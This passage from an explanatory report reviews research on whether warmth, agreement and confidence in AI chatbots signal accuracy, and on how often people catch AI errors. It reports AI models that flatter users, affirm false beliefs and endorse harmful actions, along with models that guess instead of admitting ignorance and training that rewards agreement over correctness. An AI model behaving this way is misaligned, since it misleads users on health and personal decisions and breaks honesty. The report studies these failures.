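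### Which features have causal support?

The evidence that a feature raises stated trust is strongest for competence, but competence is partly a real quality of the answers. Among features of manner, there is good evidence that a conversational style makes people more likely to believe false health claims, although it comes from one experiment. People say they trust a warm chatbot more than a cold one. The evidence that warmth changes behaviour is weak, since one experiment found more agreement with wrong answers and a larger one found no effect on decisions. Cognitive empathy also raised stated trust, perhaps by making the chatbot seem more capable. No experiment here reliably found that affective empathy, personal context or a longer list of functions increased trust, and a generally human-like design had no overall effect.

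These results show that a chatbot's manner can make false information more credible, which supports part of Maynard's hypothesis that features such as fluency and warmth get past people's defences. They give less support to the idea that companies could prevent misplaced trust by making chatbots look and sound less human, as Schneier's criticism of humanlike interfaces might suggest. More than half of the people who had first accepted the experts' advice rejected it after talking to the plainest assistant in the flood-barrier experiment, which used no emojis, praise or personal references. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway.

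## Do warmth, agreement and confidence show that an AI system is right?

People say they trust a warm chatbot more than a cold one. That would be reasonable if warm chatbots were also more accurate. Researchers have tested whether accuracy goes with warmth, agreement and confidence, all of which people find reassuring in an adviser.

### Warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made five language models friendlier and measured how many more mistakes the models then made. The models ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, informality and validation, telling it to keep the meaning and the facts the same. Then they trained each model further on the rewritten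 replies. People who compared the answers rated those from the retrained models as warmer.

Both versions of each model then answered four sets of questions, on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers reworded the medical questions, which came from exams, to sound as if a worried relative were asking. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

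The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, includes the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models correctly reject it, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief.

Ibrahim and colleagues' headline figure is a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise on plain questions was 7.43 points. The larger figures probably come from particular models and harder conditions. Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. If a model used to get 12 questions in 100 wrong, an average rise would bring that to about 19, which is seven percentage points but about 60% more mistakes. A news story that reported "7% more errors" would suggest a rise from 12 to about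 13.

The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 percentage points when questions included a sentence expressing the user's sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap, and it narrowed to 5.2 points when the user was deferential towards the model. In another test the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This raised the error rate of both versions, but the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief.

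Suppose the woman with the headache writes that she feels very low tonight and thinks ibuprofen is probably fine. Her message combines sadness with a false belief, and a model trained to be warm is especially likely to answer such a message incorrectly.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth was the cause. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from three points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference in errors. Something about the warm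 style, or about what goes with it in the training examples, evidently made the models less likely to correct people.

The experiment shows what happens when a developer makes a particular model warmer. It doesn't show that the friendliest chatbot on the market is the least accurate, because commercial chatbots differ in many other ways, and a warm model may easily be more accurate than a less capable cold one. Nor does it show that a chatbot's warmest answers are its least accurate. The researchers also used models from 2024, and they acknowledge that companies may have more sophisticated training methods. Still, the result goes further than Maynard's hypothesis that warmth carries no information about a chatbot's reliability, because added warmth was a sign of lower accuracy in these five models.

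### Why training rewards agreement

Preference training helps to explain why chatbots agree with people so readily. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

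A small preference for agreement can have a large effect on questions that raters cannot check. Preference training commonly gives each answer a score, and uses this formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. By the formula, agreement adds about 0.4 points to an answer's score. Suppose also that on easy questions they choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, so correctness adds 2.2 points. A correct answer that contradicts the user therefore outscores a wrong one that agrees. But if the question is about drug interactions and the raters know no pharmacology, they might pick the correct answer only 52% of the time. Correctness then adds less than 0.1 points, and the wrong answer that agrees with the user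 scores higher. Training pushes the chatbot towards that wrong answer, even though no rater meant to reward falsehood.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality because the chatbot had become too sycophantic.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Early studies mostly measured whether models agreed with factual claims. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, where flattery is harder to identify because a chatbot can flatter a user while contradicting him. For example, if he writes that he thinks he did something wrong, it might answer that he did what was right for him.

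Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), these included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, along with seven models that anyone can download. The researchers measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

- For 3,027 requests for advice, they compared the models with human advisers, who endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher.
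- For 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the forum's users had judged that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.
- For 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The Decoder describes someone who hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

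The paper summarizes these results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure also appears to be in percentage points, because the paper's chart for the advice questions shows how far each model was from the human rate of 39%. If so, the average model endorsed about 87% of the actions on which it took a clear position.

The researchers counted only replies that took a "clear position" and excluded those that were neutral or only implied approval. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The researchers report that counting the other replies in different ways did not change the overall conclusion.

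The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The test included only disputes in which the poster was supposedly at fault, so a model choosing sides at random would also have sided with the poster about half the time. Distinguishing flattery from poor judgement would also require knowing how often the models sided with posters who were in the right. The advice questions are more convincing because the models' rate can be compared with a human one.

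### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table compares the ratings, in points on a seven-point scale, of people whose adviser agreed with them and people whose adviser disagreed.

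| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a friendly or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, with advice supposedly from a person or from AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

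Agreement also affected what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those whose adviser had disagreed with them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had agreed.

Participants trusted the agreeable chatbot more. In the first and third experiments, they rated its capability 6–8% higher and its integrity 6–9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. In the second experiment, the adviser's agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought it was objective.

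A friendly style made no significant difference to how far people felt they were in the right or whether they would make amends. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from a machine, but that belief made no significant difference to the advice's influence on them either.

These experiments had no neutral adviser. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show the full difference between an agreeable chatbot and a critical one, and part of it may be due to the critical one making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. Nobody knew which users in the live chat had been in the right. Some had presumably behaved well, and for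 them the agreeable chatbot gave the better verdict.

Agreement can still carry some information, depending on how often a chatbot agrees with people who are right. Suppose it takes the side of 51% of people who are in the wrong, as the models did on average in the Reddit disputes, and of 90% of people who are in the right. A user who starts out with a 50% chance of being right should raise this only to 64% if the chatbot agrees with him:

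P(right | agrees) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.51 × 0.5) = 0.64

If it disagrees, the chance that he is wrong rises to 83%. The 90% is only an assumption, but when any adviser agrees too easily, its objections are stronger evidence than its approval.

### Confidence

Confidence ought to be a better guide than warmth or agreement, since people who are sure of something are often right about it. A language model also has something like a degree of confidence, because it assigns probabilities to possible answers. Users do not normally see these probabilities, so they have to judge the model's confidence from its wording.

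Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer. They also gave trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o, then asked it whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Participants saw the model's answer and explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

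One way to measure how well the estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones is to compare a random right answer with a random wrong one and see which had the higher estimate. Guessing would put the right answer higher 50% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, but people's estimates were higher for it only 59–60% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that the models' explanations did not convey.

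The researchers also found a calibration gap: people's estimates of how likely answers were to be right matched the actual share of right answers much less closely than the models' own probabilities did. If people give a set of answers a 90% chance of being correct and only 60% of them are, their estimates are 30 points too high. The researchers sorted estimates into bands, took the size of the error in each band, and averaged these errors, weighting each by the number of estimates in its band. On the multiple-choice questions, people did worse mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

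Part of that overestimate may be due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50–63% right. People used to a chatbot that does better might reasonably have expected more. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because someone who expects too much of every answer can still rank some answers above others.

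In a second set of experiments, longer explanations also increased people's confidence, but didn't make them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and the barest answers about nine. If the woman gets four paragraphs on how blood thinners work, she may feel surer of the conclusion without having any better reason to believe it.

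People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", so confidence could be a useful cue if models expressed it at the right times. Asking a model how well it will do isn't enough, though. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which people and four language models estimated their own performance at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting the results of American football games. Both groups tended to be overconfident.

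### How often leading models guess

The models in Steyvers and colleagues' study are now long out of date, but some of the best current models still answer many questions when they do not know the answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this by asking factual questions about subjects such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as follows:

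rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know, so "guessing rate" is a clearer name.

In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest guessing rate, 4%. At maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol guessed 55% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

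GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate of 59% covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. It came second on the same test for the share of questions it got right. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, and it declined or was only partly right on the remaining 9%. That makes its guessing rate about 12 out of 21, or 57%.

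For a user, the more useful number is the share of a model's answers that are right. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gave 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so about 87% of its answers were right. A model with the same knowledge but a guessing rate of 4% would give 79 right answers and fewer than one wrong one, so about 99% of its answers would be right. Getting an answer from the second model is therefore much better evidence that the answer is right.

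A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, though. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model than the leading ones, had the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The test also leaves out questions that are easy for most models, so errors should be rarer in ordinary use. The rate measures only whether a model answered, not how sure it sounded.

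### Are the trade-offs inherent?

The guessing rates suggest that developers have a good deal of choice over how often their models guess. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on an earlier version of the test, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The questions have changed since, so the comparison with 4% is rough, but the changes are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Google did not have to weaken the model to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts that model 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on its general index and credits the gains partly to fewer hallucinations. However, Google had made Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon available only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

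A model should guess less when mistakes are more harmful. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining to answer scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If there is no penalty for mistakes, it should always guess. If a mistake is as bad as a right answer is good, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake is nine times as bad, as it might be for a question about warfarin, it should be more than 90% sure.

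A ranking that counts only right answers rewards guessing, because wrong answers carry no penalty. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives models some credit for avoiding wrong guesses on this test. That counts for 5% of its general index, and the share of questions a model gets right counts for 10%.

It is less clear whether developers can make a model warmer without making it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues found the problem in models from several companies and of very different sizes, which suggests that it isn't specific to one system. They suggest that models may learn to combine warmth with tact from human writing, because people often soften the truth to be kind, and that raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness. Under both explanations, the problem comes from what models learn from, which doesn't imply that every warm model must be inaccurate. When the researchers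 instructed three models to be warm instead of retraining them, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, but it still reached 14 percentage points for one model when users stated false beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They did not test either method and call it an open question whether such methods would work. Some optimism is reasonable, since good doctors can give bad news kindly, and the warm models kept most of their knowledge.

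Agreement may be the hardest of the three to fix, because users like it. A company that made its chatbot more critical would risk losing customers to a rival that flattered them. Cheng and colleagues made GPT-4o disagree with people just by changing its instructions, but the new instructions told it to find fault with every user, so its criticism was no more informative than the other version's praise. To be useful, a chatbot's agreement has to depend on whether the user is right. Developers can check a claim about warfarin against pharmacology, but to judge a quarrel between two friends they usually have only other people's opinions to go on.

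## Do people notice when an AI system is wrong?

The wording of a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to whether it is right, so users who want to avoid its mistakes have to check some of its answers. Nobody has time to check them all. Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort checking takes.

### When is an answer worth checking?

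Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs a user 100 and a check costs her 2, in whatever unit she likes. If the system is right 95% of the time, accepting an answer unchecked costs her 5 on average, so she should check. If it is right 99% of the time, accepting costs her 1 on average, so she shouldn't bother. In general, she should accept an answer unchecked only if

chance of error × loss from an error < cost of checking

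Not checking can therefore be sensible, and more so as systems improve. But the size of the possible loss matters as much as the system's accuracy. If a wrong answer about warfarin could mean a loss of 10,000 on the same scale for the woman with the headache, she should phone a night pharmacy even if the chatbot is right 99.9% of the time.

The calculation assumes that a check always finds the error, but real checks sometimes miss it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors among the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings. A check that finds 44% of errors saves 44% as much as one that finds them all. With the 95% accurate system, it would save 2.2 on average instead of 5, barely enough to make the check worthwhile, and at 96% accuracy it would no longer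 be worth making. False alarms reduce its value further. Out of 100 answers from the 95% accurate system, someone who checked as well as these experts would rightly doubt about two and wrongly doubt nine or ten.

People seem to follow a rough version of this rule without calculating anything. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of generative AI said in interviews that they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had been doing well.

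### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Accepting a system's answers about as often as they are right is a bad rule. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a user accepts 80% of its answers at random. Out of 100 answers, she accepts 64 of the 80 right ones and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so she responds correctly in 68 cases. If she accepted everything, she would respond correctly in 80.

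Rejecting an AI system's answers helps a user only if more than half of the answers she rejects are wrong. If she rejected wrong and right answers at the same rates as the *EduPanel* experts, she would reject about nine wrong answers and eight right ones, and do only slightly better than someone who never checked.

Researchers have several ways of measuring whether people notice when an AI system is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The most common specific measure was the rate of over-reliance on wrong advice, and many experiments also measured under-reliance on right advice. These measures are simple but can mislead, because someone whose answer matches the AI system's may have reached that answer without relying on the advice (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*,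 2025).

Most of the experiments therefore asked people for an answer before showing them the advice. The interesting cases are those in which exactly one of the two is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the four possible outcomes these names:

| User's first answer | AI advice | User's final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
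| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Two measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, come from this table:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

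Researchers can measure how often people follow an AI system's correct advice and how often they reject its wrong advice. Someone who always takes the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A person who could tell good advice from bad would score highly on both. Neither measure uses how much people say they trust the system, which, according to Raees and Papangelis, is not evidence of whether their reliance is appropriate.

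### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, secretly controlled whether an AI assistant was right. They ran three experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in all. Each person tried seven short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

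In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The last figure overstates how gullible people were, because many would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, so nobody can calculate relative self-reliance. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide to the harm. Wrong advice could affect people only when they looked at it, which was about 53% of the time, so it must have led to roughly 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations. In most of the other cases where people followed wrong advice, they would probably have answered wrongly without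 the chatbot.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 on a scale of 0 to 100. Their accuracy rose by about five points overall, because right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. Confidence rose roughly twice as much as accuracy. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its answer.

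| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with the chatbot | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, unlimited time | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The 30-second time limit did not reliably change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, but it made them less accurate. On a puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the limit and 46.9% without it. Correct advice from the chatbot could more than make up for this. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

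Payment and feedback helped people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who received both rejected twice as many wrong answers and accepted slightly more right ones. The experiment always combined payment with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. These participants still did worse with wrong advice than with no chatbot, solving 45.5% of the puzzles compared with 64.2%.

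People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less affected by bad advice, and the same was true, to a smaller extent, of people who enjoy thinking hard. It is unclear whether trust led people to follow the chatbot or resulted from it, because they rated their trust after the puzzles, when some had already come to depend on the chatbot.

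Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with deliberately handing a task to a tool, as people do with a calculator. Across the experiments, people followed the chatbot's answer in 73.2% of the trials in which they consulted it and it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave classified these trials as surrender. But a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered, so the classification does not show how little people thought about the answer.

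Wharton Executive Education (2026) repeats the theory's larger claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Seven puzzles designed to have tempting wrong answers are narrow evidence for that claim.

### Saying "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured it in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few people remember such things, and online text seldom mentions them. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these questions wrong.

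In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI answers do above many search results, and the rates without payment were 35% and 1%.

People with AI advice were also less accurate. In the three larger experiments, when no money was at stake, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI, so the advice must have displaced many correct answers. In the one experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people without AI rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 and people with it at 75.9, about two and a half times as high. When people played for money, the ratings were 37.7 and 73.5, which fits the near doubling described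 in the paper's abstract.

Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain by answering only when they were more than 50% sure. Based on the average results of the paid groups in the second experiment, someone without AI would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and someone with it about 38 cents. Paying people made them ask for advice less often and answer somewhat more accurately. It raised the share of "I don't know" responses only modestly, and not significantly in the second experiment.

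The drop in "I don't know" answers is not very surprising, because people normally stop saying they don't know something once they have looked it up. A film encyclopaedia would probably have the same effect. Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare the model with another source of wrong answers, so the experiments do not show that AI is especially bad in this respect. If participants really thought the advice was about 76% likely to be right, they had good reason to answer, and their mistake was believing the advice so readily.

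### Was it reasonable to defer?

The main objection to both sets of experiments is that people are used to chatbots that are usually right, whereas Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time and Marcoccia and colleagues' model was wrong nearly always. Even someone who sensibly defers to a source with a good record will look foolish if an experimenter secretly makes it unreliable.

Shaw and Nave's numbers support the objection. If people behaved as they did in the first experiment, but the chatbot were right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone. The chatbot would help them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered their film questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has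 tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

The objection does not explain all the results, because participants who received feedback could see that many answers were wrong, and bad advice still lowered their accuracy by almost 19 points. This kind of puzzle also takes only a few seconds to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. Participants with nothing to gain may not bother to check even that, so the failure to check is most informative in the group that was playing for money.

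Rarer errors may also be harder to notice. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking a system's work at first, then letting it take over once it seemed to be doing a good job. In ordinary use, people might therefore catch a smaller share of errors than Shaw and Nave's participants did, but still suffer less harm because there are fewer errors. For example, if a system makes 50 errors in 100 answers and its user catches ten, she misses 40, but if it makes only two errors and she catches neither, she misses two. To find out how people behave, researchers would need to observe them using an assistant that is right 95% or 99% of the time over many questions.

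### Mistakes that professionals miss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not much. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

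Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had six written cases to diagnose and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered and scored 84.9% on average. The other group, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. The base-rate objection applies to both medical studies, since the advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of the second group's cases in this trial.

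Programmers can check an AI system's answers more easily than doctors can, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that the available checks did not reveal. People readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects and still felt highly confident after checking, because their checks were too generic to expose the problem or they misread the evidence they found.

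People don't always name the errors they notice. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), users reviewed responses that broke one of the requirements in their request. When the system asked no clarifying questions, users reported noticing the specific fault in 50% of the faulty responses, but named it when asking for changes in only 38%. They at least suspected that something was wrong in 73%. When the system asked clarifying questions first, users named 23% of the faults near the points it had asked about and 37% of the others. A sensible question may have led them to assume that the system had dealt with that point.

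People also often miss a system's errors on the questions where their help would be most useful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the suggestion was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

### Good advice that people ignore

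Experts may commonly make the opposite mistake of relying too little on AI. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that experienced radiologists are more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with members of the public who had help from an AI system. In three of the four ways of displaying the system's suggestions, the tutors were more often wrong when the system was right.

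*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in training, worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model as well as the usual resources scored a median of 76%. Those with only the usual resources scored 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors who could consult it would apparently have done much better by simply adopting its answers. They may have rejected good advice, but they may also have missed the model's best answers because they asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

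People have a stronger reason to catch an AI's mistakes when they are competing. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents, and then made a final choice. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. But when one agent repeated the players' own wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the players passed over the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

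These players were far harder to mislead than Shaw and Nave's participants. They knew the subject, committed to an answer first, and could watch the agents make mistakes. Their errors also fell with practice, from 28% to 18% over the rounds. On another type of question, teams could stop an agent from answering. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, although 73% of these decisions came later than they should have.

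People may also ignore good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when someone evaluating them for a job could see how much they did so. The effect was equivalent to overruling about 14% of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. This may be sensible for a worker who wants to look competent, even if her answers get worse.

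### What people do in ordinary use

Evidence from real-world use is harder to interpret, because researchers seldom know which answers were wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that gave some doctors access to a chatbot's assessments. The researchers found no detectable difference between those doctors' notes and other doctors' notes. This is evidence against doctors copying the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

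Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced an output such as a document or code, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Users may scrutinise work less when it looks polished. However, they may also have checked it outside the conversation, where Anthropic could not see, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague.

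Survey results are more reassuring. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three quarters said they checked its output at least some of the time. The paper also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center finding that 46% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results did not trust them.

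These survey answers are compatible with the experiments. In the browser-tracking study by Yazan and colleagues, 68% of people consulted a source other than AI for at least one question, which is close to the share of survey respondents who say they check some of the time. Far fewer did so for every question. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say she checks sometimes and still accept most of the wrong answers she receives.

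## How do AI systems come to deceive the people who trust them?

Deception is more than error. A chatbot's mistake can give someone with a headache a false belief about ibuprofen, but so can a misprint on the packet, and nobody would say the misprint deceived them. Deception is also harder to guard against than error, because a deceiver can adapt to whatever checks a person makes.

### Does deception need intent?

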